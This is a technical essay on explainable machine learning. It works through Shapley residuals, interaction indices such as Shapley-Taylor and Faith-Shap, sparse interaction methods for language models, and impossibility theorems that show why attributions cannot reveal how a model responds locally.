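The residual describes a game, so its meaning depends on the value function. Kumar and colleagues prove a result for each of the two main value functions when the model is a sum of two parts, one that uses only the features in S and one that uses only the rest. With the marginal value function, the residual of S is zero however strongly the features correlate. With the conditional value function, which draws left-out features from cases that match the known ones, the residual is guaranteed to be zero only if the features in S are also independent of the others.

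The linear model x₁ + 3x₂, evaluated at (1, 1), shows the difference when both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation a. Given x₁ = 1, the expected value of x₂ is a. The conditional rule gives v({1}) = 1 + 3a, v({2}) = 3 + a and v({1, 2}) = 4, so d = −4a. The Shapley values are 1 + a and 3 − a, and for positive a both residuals have norm 2a. With a correlation of 0.9, the two features get nearly equal values of 1.9 and 2.1, although the model gives one of them three times the weight of the other. The residual norms of 1.8 indicate a problem. The marginal rule gives values of 1 and 3 and residuals of zero at every correlation.

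A marginal residual above zero means that the model contains an interaction, but a conditional residual above zero can come from interaction in the model, dependence in the data or both. The conditional residual can also be zero when both are present. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, work through x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with the same kind of correlated features. Under the conditional rule, each feature contributes 1 + a when it joins first and 3 − 3a when it joins second. The norm of the residual is |1 − 2a|, which is 1 when the features are independent, falls to zero at a correlation of 0.5 and then rises again. At 0.5 each feature contributes 1.5 in either order, so the game is additive even though the model multiplies its features and the features depend on each other. Michiels and colleagues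 subtract the Shapley value directly from each contribution, which makes their norms √2 times as large. They prefer to split each conditional value into a model part and a dependence part.

The two effects cancel because they have opposite signs. The product makes the features worth more together than apart, while positive correlation makes them worth less together because each carries some of the other's information. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes these cases as synergistic and redundant interactions. Taking the norm of the residual removes its sign, so a reader who sees only the norms can't tell a synergistic pair of features from a redundant one.

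Even under the marginal rule, residuals of zero at a single input do not prove that a model is additive, although Kumar and colleagues prove that an additive model gives residuals of zero. At (1, 0, 1), the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃ has Shapley values of 1, 0 and 0. Its residuals are all zero, because x₂ is at its mean and the product has an expected value of zero in every coalition. But raising x₂ from 0 to 1 would add 2 to the output. An auditor could therefore be wrong to conclude from a zero Shapley value and a zero residual that the model ignores a feature. Checking the residuals at many inputs would reduce the risk.

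### Offices, mortality and income

Kumar and colleagues first tested the idea on the office data, which has 20,560 records. They trained the tree, limited to a depth of 3, on three quarters of the records. On the rest, it separated occupied from empty rooms almost perfectly (the area under the ROC curve was 0.991, where 1 is perfect). They then computed marginal Shapley values and residuals for 1,000 test instances, using 50 rows of data as the reference.

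Light readings around 320 produced a cluster of instances with Shapley values close to zero and large residuals. At most other readings, the light level nearly determines the prediction. At 320, the tree gives high probabilities at some hours and low ones at others, and they average 0.40. The table above shows one of these instances, at ten o'clock. The paper's text gives the tree's prediction for it as 0.25, but the figure gives 0.01. The figure must be right, because light's contribution of −0.24 when added after the hour takes the output from 0.25 to 0.01.

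Here the residual distinguishes a feature with two large, opposite effects from one with no effect. But a two-feature game has only four values, and printing all four would give the reader more information than a Shapley value and a residual. Larger models are a better test, and Kumar and colleagues ran additional experiments on two of them.

The first was a survival model with seven variables, built from 5,000 trees and trained on health-survey records of 9,932 people. The Shapley values for blood pressure rose with blood pressure, and being male raised the predicted risk of death at every age. The residuals showed that blood pressure also had substantial unexplained importance for middle-aged people, whatever their reading, as did sex for middle-aged men. The researchers suggest that age, sex and blood pressure interact in this group. They may, but the researchers plotted scaled residuals,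 and the scaling alone could produce some of the pattern. Age usually dominates predictions of mortality, but it contributes little for people of roughly average age. Their total contributions are therefore smaller, and dividing by a smaller total makes the same interaction look larger. Plotting the unscaled norms as well would help settle this.

The second model was a random forest of ten trees that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sex had Shapley values close to zero for both men and women, though they varied more among women. The residuals for sex were low for practically all the men, but among the women they were low almost only for those married to a civilian spouse who lived with them. The forest therefore used sex in combination with other features for many women, but an auditor who looked only at the Shapley values would probably have concluded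 that sex hardly mattered. The residuals don't show whether the combination helps or harms these women, or which features sex interacts with. The researchers identified marital status as one such feature by breaking down the residuals by marital status.

None of these experiments has a right answer to compare with. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their validation as internal because, they argue, a residual measures what the Shapley values lose and isn't a competing explanation. The mathematics establishes that residuals measure this loss, but not how large a residual should be before someone distrusts the corresponding Shapley value, or whether such a warning would improve anybody's decisions. The researchers ran no tests with users, and they caution that people may misunderstand residuals just as they misunderstand Shapley values.

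### The cost, and other ways to measure the loss

Computing exact residuals requires the value of every coalition. According to Kumar and colleagues, this limits them to models with about 20 to 30 features. Sampling works well for Shapley values because they are averages, but it can only prove that a residual isn't zero. Four coalition values are enough to prove this if they show that the feature contributes different amounts to two coalitions. Proving that a residual is zero requires checking every coalition or knowing something about the model's structure.

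The method requires too much computation for the models that many researchers now study. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024), which examines language models, defines the residual but instead uses an approximation that measures interactions between pairs.

A diagnostic from later work needs less computation. It rebuilds the coalition values from the explanation and compares them with the real ones. In the office example, the Shapley values are −0.04 for light and −0.19 for the hour. Adding each to the average of 0.24 gives an estimated output of 0.20 when only the light is known and 0.05 when only the hour is known. The real values are 0.40 and 0.25, so both estimates are 0.20 too low.

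*HyperSHAP* (2025) summarizes such errors as an R², which is 1 when the explanation recovers every coalition value. The R² weights coalitions so that the Shapley values are the best additive fit, and the paper also uses it to score longer explanations that include numbers for pairs or larger groups. In the paper's games, short explanations mostly reached a very high R², although larger groups did interact. This is some evidence that games in practice are simpler than a count of dimensions suggests. The evidence is indirect for feature attribution because the players in these games are the settings of a learning algorithm, and an explanation that includes pairs is already longer than a list of Shapley values.

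Two papers extend this approach to larger games. *TT-FSI* (2026) speeds up the calculation of the best-fitting explanation for groups up to a given size, which recovers the game exactly if no larger groups interact. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) covers models with too many coalitions to list, including CLIP, which matches images with text. It estimates the R² by sampling 1,000 coalitions, rebuilding their values from the scores for single features and pairs, and comparing the results with the model's actual outputs.

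A sampled R² is practical when exact residuals are not, but it gives only one score for the whole game. For x₁ + 2x₂x₃, it would show that the three Shapley values describe the game poorly, but not that the value for x₁ is perfectly reliable. Residuals do show this, which is more useful to someone who cares about one feature, such as sex in the income model.

Neither measure directly shows which features interact. In principle the residuals of sets could, since a set with a residual of zero does not interact with the features outside it, but in a trained model few sets are likely to have a residual of exactly zero. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, use a statistical test to help divide the features into groups whose members interact significantly, and then explain the prediction as a sum over the groups. *Shapley Sets* (2023) also replaces separate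 values with joint ones. For x₁ + 2x₂x₃, it keeps x₁ by itself and gives x₂ and x₃ a single attribution.

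## Can interaction terms restore what was lost?

One number for each group of features is enough to describe any game without losing information. Economists call these numbers Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi, who introduced them in the 1950s, and mathematicians call them the Möbius transform of the game.

### Harsanyi dividends

A group's dividend is the part of its value that its smaller subgroups don't account for. For a single feature, it is v({i}). For a pair, it is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}), the difference that fixed the size of the residuals in two-feature games. For any group S, the dividend m(S) and the formula that recovers the game from the dividends are

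$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}m(T)$$

The dividends are also the fixed amounts in the simple games from the argument for the Shapley value's uniqueness.

For x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the dividend of {x₁} is 1 and that of {x₂, x₃} is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. The dividend of all three features is 3 − 1 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 0, and the other four are also 0. The two nonzero dividends therefore describe the whole game. The additive model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ instead has three dividends of 1, one for each feature. Dividends, like residuals, therefore distinguish the two models.

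As the uniqueness argument showed, the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the group's members. The orders of joining give the same result. Feature i's contribution is the sum of the dividends of the groups that it completes, as *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) sets out, and i is the last member of a group S to arrive in one order out of |S|:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

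Adding up each feature's shares of the dividends loses the information. In the additive model, x₂'s value of 1 is its own dividend, while in x₁ + 2x₂x₃ it is half of a dividend that x₂ shares with x₃. For the rejected applicant in the admissions example, gender and department each have a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of −2. Each feature's 1 cancels its half of the −2, so both Shapley values are zero.

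### Stopping at pairs

A game with 20 features has 1,048,575 dividends, so most practical methods report numbers only for groups up to some size k, the order of the explanation. They then need a rule for dealing with the dividends of larger groups. The published rules differ, and a model with one three-way term is enough to show how:

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1+2x_2x_3+6x_1x_2x_3$$

With independent features of mean zero, the prediction at (1, 1, 1) is 9, and the dividends are 1 for {x₁}, 2 for {x₂, x₃} and 6 for all three features. Each feature has a Shapley value of 3. An explanation of order two has to assign the 6 to single features, pairs or both.

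Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed the Shapley interaction index in 1999. For a pair, it measures how much the presence of one feature changes the contribution of the other, averaged over coalitions of the remaining features:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl[v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)\bigr]$$

For x₁ and x₂, the bracket is 0 when x₃ is unknown and 6 when x₃ is known, so the index is 3. Single features keep their Shapley values.

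The Shapley-Taylor index of order k, which Mukund Sundararajan, Kedar Dhamdhere and Ashish Agarwal published in 2020, gives every group smaller than k its own dividend. It splits the dividend of each larger group equally among that group's subgroups of size k, so when k is 2, each pair here receives 2 of the 6.

Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg's n-Shapley values start from the Shapley interaction index and adjust the values for smaller groups of features so that all the terms add up to the prediction. At order two, the adjustment subtracts half of each pair's index from the Shapley value of each feature in the pair.

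*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the weighted least-squares fit behind the Shapley values to pairs and larger groups of features. The fit gives the scores that best reproduce the coalition values.

| Group | Dividend | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap, n-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
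| x₁, x₂ | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| x₁, x₃ | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 6 | – | – | – |
| Sum | 9 | 20 | 9 | 9 |

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values agree at order two for every game with three features, but they differ for larger games. For the product of four centred features at (1, 1, 1, 1), Faith-Shap gives −1/5 to each feature and 3/10 to each pair, while n-Shapley gives −1/4 and 1/3.

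The Shapley interaction index has a clear meaning for each pair of features. If x₁ is already known, x₂'s Shapley value in the remaining game is 4, and if x₁ is left out, it is 1, so x₁ raises it by 3. But the numbers add up to 20 for a prediction of 9, so they are not shares of the prediction. Averaging can also hide an interaction between two features, as it hid gender in the admissions rule. If {x₁, x₂} had a dividend of 1 and the three features together had a dividend of −2, the index for x₁ and x₂ would be zero.

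The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap numbers both add up to 9, but their errors differ. Adding the Shapley-Taylor numbers within each coalition gives the right value for each feature alone but overestimates each pair by 2. Faith-Shap underestimates each feature alone by 1 and overestimates each pair by 1, which halves the total squared error from 12 to 6. However, it assigns −1 to x₂, even though x₂ changes nothing by itself and never lowers the value of any coalition.

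### Why the axioms no longer decide

Shapley's four axioms extend naturally to groups of features, but above order one, where groups get their own scores, they allow many answers. Suppose we explain the term 6x₁x₂x₃ with scores for single features and pairs. Symmetry requires the same score s for each feature and the same score p for each pair, and efficiency requires 3s + 3p = 6. Shapley-Taylor gives s = 0 and p = 2, Faith-Shap gives s = −1 and p = 3, and the ordinary Shapley values (s = 2, p = 0) also satisfy the equation. At order one there are no pairs, so 3s = 6 and s must be 2.

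Each index therefore depends on an additional requirement. Grabisch and Roubens required a pair's number to equal the change in one member's value when the other is present, and dropped the efficiency requirement for groups. Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal required large dividends to go to the largest groups that the explanation reports. Tsai and colleagues consider both requirements less natural than Shapley's own axioms and object that Shapley-Taylor favours the largest groups too much. They require a good fit instead. This is a sensible requirement for an explanation, but it doesn't determine one index without further choices. If all coalitions count equally in the fit, the result is a different index, Faith-Banzhaf, which doesn't satisfy efficiency.

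The choice should depend on what the reader wants to know. A reader who wants to estimate the model's output from part of the input has reason to prefer the best fit, while one who wants to know what a pair does by itself needs its dividend, which Shapley-Taylor reports only if the order is three or more. The methods agree when the order equals the number of features. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) gives a two-feature example in which n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all return the dividends.

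### Interactions that need a third feature

The three-way model also illustrates a case that Kumar and colleagues raise against Shapley-Taylor. Its feature x₁ adds 1 to the empty coalition, to {x₂} and to {x₃}, but 7 to {x₂, x₃}, so it interacts with the other features only when both are known. In a Shapley-Taylor explanation of order three, the entries for {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} are zero, and the interaction appears only in the entry for all three features. A reader who checked only the pairs would conclude that x₁ acts alone. The reader could tell from the nonzero Shapley residual of x₁ that it doesn't.

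An explanation that stops at order two has no entry for all three features together, so that group's dividend of 6 is spread over the other groups. The pair {x₁, x₂} gets 2 or 3 even though its own dividend is zero. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) describes the general effect, in which the dividends of groups above the chosen order are redistributed among the smaller groups. A reader can't tell from the numbers alone whether a pair's score comes from the pair itself or from larger groups that contain it.

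Raising the order of the interaction terms reduces this problem but lengthens the explanation. With 20 features, each prediction's explanation contains 210 numbers at order two and 1,350 at order three. People who find 20 Shapley values hard to absorb are unlikely to get much from 1,350 scores, so a higher order mainly helps software that searches or plots them.

### Models with only small interactions

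A low-order explanation is complete if the model has no larger interactions. Statisticians have a way of describing such models, called functional ANOVA (from "analysis of variance"), which splits a function into parts that depend on one feature, two features and so on:

$$f(x)=f_\emptyset+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

Each part averages to zero over any one of its features. When the features are independent, a group's dividend at the input x equals the value of its part there. In the running example, the parts are x₁ and 2x₂x₃. Because the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the output. If each feature has variance 1, these variances are 1 and 4, so the product accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in the model's predictions.

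A generalised additive model contains only single-feature parts, so a set of curves shows it completely. If the model also contains pairs, each pair needs a surface or a heat map. In either case, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values of the matching order return the parts exactly, because there are no dividends from larger groups of features to redistribute. The Shapley interaction index does not return the single-feature parts when the model contains pairs, because its values for single features are still the Shapley values, which include shares of the pairs.

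Some researchers ensure this by restricting the model in advance. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026), a case study on the immune disorder APDS, sets the dividend of every group above a chosen size to zero. The model multiplies each remaining dividend by the smallest feature value in its group and adds the products to get the score. With 20 clinical features and groups of at most two, the model would need at most 210 numbers, the same for every patient. That is much better than 210 new numbers for each prediction, provided that the restricted model predicts well enough.

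The parts, taken as functions, contain more information than the dividends at one input. Suppose each feature is distributed symmetrically around zero. Then x₁ + 2x₂x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂³x₃ have the same dividends at (1, 1, 1), but raising x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 2 to the first model's output and 14 to the second's. The dividends preserve the whole game at (1, 1, 1), but the game only describes what happens when features are known or unknown.

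### Hundreds of words

For a language model, the players are usually the words, sentences or documents in its input, and researchers leave a player out by replacing it with a mask. A 500-word review contains 124,750 pairs of words that could interact. These interactions matter because words change one another's meaning. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words attribute positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails" separately, although the positive sentiment comes from the two together.

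SPEX looks for the few interactions that matter without listing all the candidates. It works with Fourier coefficients, which, like dividends, assign one number to each group and together determine every coalition value:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

Kang and colleagues chose these because dividends amplify noise. The dividend of a group of ten is a sum of 1,024 coalition values with alternating signs, so independent errors in those values produce an error about 32 times as large in the dividend. An earlier algorithm based on dividends failed in practice for this reason.

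SPEX's search uses methods from error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over noisy channels. It chooses sets of masks that add the Fourier coefficients together in 256 bins. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins will contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then shifts the masks systematically, and the large coefficient changes sign according to which features belong to its group. The pattern of signs is a coded message that identifies the group. For 100 features, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model, while there are 75 million groups of five features alone.

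Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about written passages, with inputs of up to about 1,000 features. They measured R² over 10,000 random masks per input. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20 per cent better than methods that score single features. In HotpotQA, one of the question sets, annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf did, whatever the number of model runs. For one passage of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was exactly the three marked sentences.

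The number of runs is still a problem for large models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced it about tenfold. Butler and colleagues ran the language model on randomly masked inputs, fitted boosted decision trees to the outputs as a substitute for the model, and read the interactions off the trees. Across four datasets, the result was roughly 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. With the same number of runs, SPEX was mostly no better than LASSO. They chose LASSO for the comparison because SHAP had done far worse on this test, with an R² below zero. But the test mostly measures something that Shapley values weren't designed to fit, because random masks hide about half of a long input and Shapley values give coalitions of that size very little weight.

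*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* extends the substitute idea with a method called ProxySHAP, which calculates the trees' interactions exactly and then, where this helps, uses the sampled coalitions to estimate how far they differ from the model's. The researchers built their experiments on shapiq, a software package for computing Shapley interactions that several of them had helped write. Kang and colleagues had noted that the package's benchmark contained no dataset with more than 20 features, while ProxySHAP handles more than 1,000. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an earlier regression method, often by orders of magnitude.

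The correction works less well for larger groups. For groups of k features out of n, its variance can grow in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of sampled coalitions, so triples among 100 features require far more than 10,000 runs of the model. For CLIP, the correction made the calculation about ten times as long and did not improve the results. The paper acknowledges that the comparison may also be biased, because many of the models in the tabular tests were themselves boosted trees, which are easy for a tree-based method to imitate. However, ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of models.

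### Are the interactions sparse, and can anyone read them?

All these methods save work by assuming that a few interactions dominate. Decent evidence supports this assumption in language models. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set extracted from the trees, for both film reviews and image captions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning changes the interactions in a model, also reports strong evidence that these interactions are highly sparse.

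But a game can be sparse in one system of coordinates and dense in another. Suppose a model computes "x₁ OR x₂ OR … OR x₁₀" and all ten inputs are 1. Any one input is enough to make the output 1, so every nonempty coalition has the same value. All 1,023 dividends are then equal in size, with alternating signs, and the Fourier coefficients of the nonempty groups are also equal in size. Coordinates built on "or" instead of "and" need only one term. A passage that answers a question in ten different sentences might behave like this, and a search for a few large coefficients would have trouble with it. Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail when there is no sparse structure.

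ProxySPEX needs a second assumption, that large groups matter mainly when their subgroups do. Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. When they removed one member from an important group, the remaining group was also important more than 80 per cent of the time. Part of this pattern comes from using Fourier coefficients to measure importance. A single dividend for a group of three produces Fourier coefficients of equal size for all eight of its subsets, so a pure three-way interaction would score 100 per cent even if no pair had any effect by itself. The pattern is a good reason to use boosted trees, which find such structures easily, but it doesn't show that small groups matter on their own. In simulations with sparse interactions that lacked the pattern, the trees performed badly.

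It is less clear whether people can use the results. Two hundred coefficients are a lot for a person to read, even if they are few compared with the game's 2⁵⁰⁰ coalitions. Fourier coefficients are also hard to interpret directly. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, for example, x₂ and x₃ each have their own coefficient, although neither affects the output without the other. Software can convert the coefficients into dividends or any of the indices above. Both teams still concede that interactions are harder to understand than scores for single features, and they ask for better ways to display them.

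Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of the word "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", and the researchers suggest that the model may have been responding to the famous version of the puzzle. This hypothesis is more useful than SHAP's attribution to one repeated word, but it would still need testing, for example by telling the same story in different words.

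### Fewer pieces instead of more numbers

*Shapley Sets* shortens the explanation by merging features that interact. It treats two sets of features as interacting if the value of their union differs from the sum of their values by more than a threshold. When a feature interacts with a set, the algorithm splits the set in half and tests each half, repeating until it finds the individual features responsible. For n features, the number of tests grows roughly as n log n, far more slowly than the number of coalitions.

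In tests on three artificial functions, the method had an error of zero, while the Shapley values had average errors between 0.3 and 1.2. The scoring guaranteed this result because it treated the whole value of a group as the correct attribution for each feature in it. For 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the correct attribution was 2 for each feature, so the Shapley values of 1 and 1 counted as wrong. The zero error does show that the algorithm found the right groups. On real data, the groups depended heavily on the threshold when the method used the conditional value function.

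The larger difficulty is that groups merge in chains. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the features x₁ and x₃ never appear in the same term, but both interact with x₂, so all three end up in one group. The three-way model from the table also becomes a single group with the value 9, which is just the prediction. In many trained models, at least weak interactions link most of the features, so the method returns either one large group or a partition that depends on the threshold.

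Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, give up dividing the prediction and look for the smallest coalition that guarantees it. For a model that outputs a class y, a coalition C gets the score

$$\mathcal{E}(C)=1-\frac{\log P(Y=y\mid C\text{ fixed})}{\log P(Y=y)}$$

where the features outside C vary as they do in the data. The score is 1 if fixing C makes the output certain, and 0 if it leaves the probability unchanged. Their example is a system that fails only if both of its components do, with failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8. After a failure, the rare fault scores 0.9, the common one scores 0.1 and the pair scores 1. If both components are working, each scores 1 by itself, because either is enough to prevent a failure. The scores don't have to add up, so neither component loses credit to the other.

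The method handles the admissions rule well. If the features are independent and both values of each are equally common, fixing only the rejected applicant's gender or only the department leaves the probability of rejection at one half. Each feature therefore scores 0 alone, but the two score 1 together, so the search returns the pair, whose joint effect does not show up in the two Shapley values of zero.

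Oesterle and colleagues also tested ICECREAM on a random forest that classified 1,000 German loan applications by risk. For one application that the forest rated high-risk, the smallest sufficient coalition was age group, housing and job status, and the rating stayed the same when they randomised the other 18 features. The three features with the largest SHAP values were the purpose of the loan, housing and personal status. When they randomised features from the smallest SHAP value to the largest, the rating stayed the same for 16 features instead of 18. On average, across all the applications with a small sufficient coalition, the two approaches kept predictions about equally stable. But ICECREAM also showed how many features were needed, which a ranking doesn't.

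The search can be slow because it scores every coalition of one size before moving to the next. The loan test, with 21 features and a limit of four per coalition, has 7,546 coalitions to score. Applications with no sufficient coalition within that limit get no explanation. The score also doesn't work for continuous outputs, where any exact value has probability zero, so it can't explain a prediction of 3 from x₁ + 2x₂x₃.

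## Does a Shapley value show how the model responds when an input changes?

Interaction terms can restore everything in a game, but even the whole game may not show what happens when someone types a different value into the model. A model with a single feature is enough to show this. In their 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues use

$$f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$$

where x follows a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the output is 2. The average output is 2 − E[(X − 1)²] = 2 − 2 = 0, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. A person with x = 1 who wants a higher score might see the positive value, notice that 1 is above the average of 0, and decide to raise x further. But the curve peaks at x = 1. The output falls to 1.99 at both 0.9 and 1.1, and to 1 at both 0 and 2.

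The Shapley value loses no information about the game in this example, because with one feature there is only one nonempty coalition, the Shapley residual is zero, and there are no interactions. The value of 2 correctly measures how far the output is above average, but that has no fixed relation to the slope of the curve. This problem is easy to miss in linear models, where dividing a feature's Shapley value by the feature's distance from its average gives the feature's weight. The same division here gives a slope of 2, while the true slope at x = 1 is 0.

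### One value, opposite slopes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem extends beyond the quadratic. Its theorems apply to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up as the efficiency axiom requires, whatever reference data it uses. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Marginal Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the input of interest.

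Together, the two properties settle the attribution for any model that uses only one feature: it must be the output minus the average output. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income. An applicant earns $40,000 and scores 10, and the reference is someone who earns $80,000. Income's Shapley value is then 10 minus the score at $80,000, whatever happens in between:

| Score near $40,000 | Score at $80,000 | Shapley value of income |
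|---|---|---|
| rises with income | 5 | 5 |
| falls with income | 5 | 5 |
| rises with income | 15 | −5 |
| falls with income | 15 | −5 |

The first and last of these models need to change direction only once between the two incomes. An applicant who learns only that income's Shapley value is 5 cannot tell whether a small raise would help.

The general proof works the same way, for any behaviour of the model within some distance of the input and any number φ. The model follows the chosen behaviour within that distance and bends outside it so that the average output over the references equals the prediction minus φ. The feature's attribution is then φ. Some of the reference data must lie outside that distance, since otherwise the bend wouldn't affect the average. The class of models must also be rich enough to contain functions with the chosen behaviour near the input and a couple of straight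 pieces elsewhere. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, meet this requirement because they compute piecewise linear functions, and a large enough network can compute any such function.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a limit on hypothesis tests. A user sees the attributions for one input and has to decide, for example, whether raising a feature raises or lowers the model's output. The test's specificity is the probability that the user concludes "raises" when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that the user concludes "lowers" when that is true. Both are worst cases over all the models for which the claim holds. Suppose two models have the same attributions, but raising the feature raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The user concludes "lowers" with the same probability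 h for both, so specificity is at most 1 − h and sensitivity is at most h. Their sum is therefore at most 1, which a user could also achieve by ignoring the attributions and flipping a coin.

This standard is based on the worst case, so a rule that was right for 999 of every 1,000 trained networks would still fail it. The theorem therefore shows that attributions alone can't guarantee anything about the model's local behaviour, which is a weaker claim than saying that people who rely on them are usually wrong.

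A second result concerns averages over models, and here the class is very simple. Take f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and let the references have mean 0 and variance 0.75. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The Shapley value is 0.25a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 4. For values of a between 0.5 and 4, about 31 per cent of draws, the Shapley value and the slope have opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a family of such models with different powers in place of the square, and give an error rate between 25 and 50 per cent. (The bound relies on references that average zero, a condition missing from the proposition as printed.)

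Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that drew this kind of inference. In 2021, Liu and colleagues analyzed cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it requires features with more than a few possible values, and a criterion has only two: applied or not applied. But opposite contributions can cancel for two-valued features too, as they did for gender in the admissions rule.

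### Tests on trained networks

The theorems don't establish whether the problem is serious in networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tested whether attributions could predict if raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

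SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in nearly every experiment. Three methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input sometimes did much better on the tables: the plain gradient, an averaged version called SmoothGrad, and LIME, which fits a linear model nearby. On the images, all five methods were close to guessing. The paper plots correct detections against false alarms but gives no summary score. Results were similar for ranges from 1 to 50 per cent.

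The first comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because it tests a rule that fails even for a linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if the feature's attribution was above a threshold. But if f(x) = x and the average is 0, someone with x = −1 gets a Shapley value of −1, although raising x would raise the output. When a linear model's features are spread symmetrically around their averages, the sign of the Shapley value is unrelated to the sign of the weight, so the rule can do no better than guessing. A user who also checked whether the feature was above or below its average would predict perfectly on that model. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because other researchers have interpreted attributions this way in published work. The experiment shows that this interpretation is a bad one, but not how a more careful one would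 do on trained networks.

The sensitivity test is fairer, since a feature with a large weight in a linear model tends to get a large Shapley value. Near-random results on this test are evidence against SHAP, at least for the tables. The image results are weaker evidence, because SHAP attributed the output to blocks of pixels while the questions were about single pixels, and because the other methods also failed.

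### Simpler models and direct questions

The impossibility result does not apply if one already knows enough about the model. For a linear model, a single Shapley value gives the slope, unless the feature is exactly at its average. For a generalised additive model, one value is not enough, because the quadratic is itself an additive model, but plotting a feature's Shapley values over many inputs traces its curve up to a constant.

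*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a user must know about a model for an explanation to be informative. The paper starts with the set of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows, including the prediction. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, where complexity means the ability to fit random noise. An explanation can rule out some functions without being informative. In the income example, a Shapley value of 5 rules out every model whose score at $80,000 isn't 5, but the remaining models can take any shape around $40,000. The paper proves that SHAP explanations are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative if the trees are shallow. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general but informative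 if the function's slopes and curvature are small. A developer could therefore make an explanation informative by also disclosing that the model is simple or smooth, or by assuring users that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

The other way out is to ask the model. Three runs of the quadratic, at 0.9, 1 and 1.1, reveal the peak that the Shapley value missed. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs a simple version of this needs. Suppose the output can't change by more than L times the change in the input. To find out whether changes of up to δ in one feature can move the output by a significant amount ε, the user tries n random changes within the range and looks for a large enough response. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

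$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

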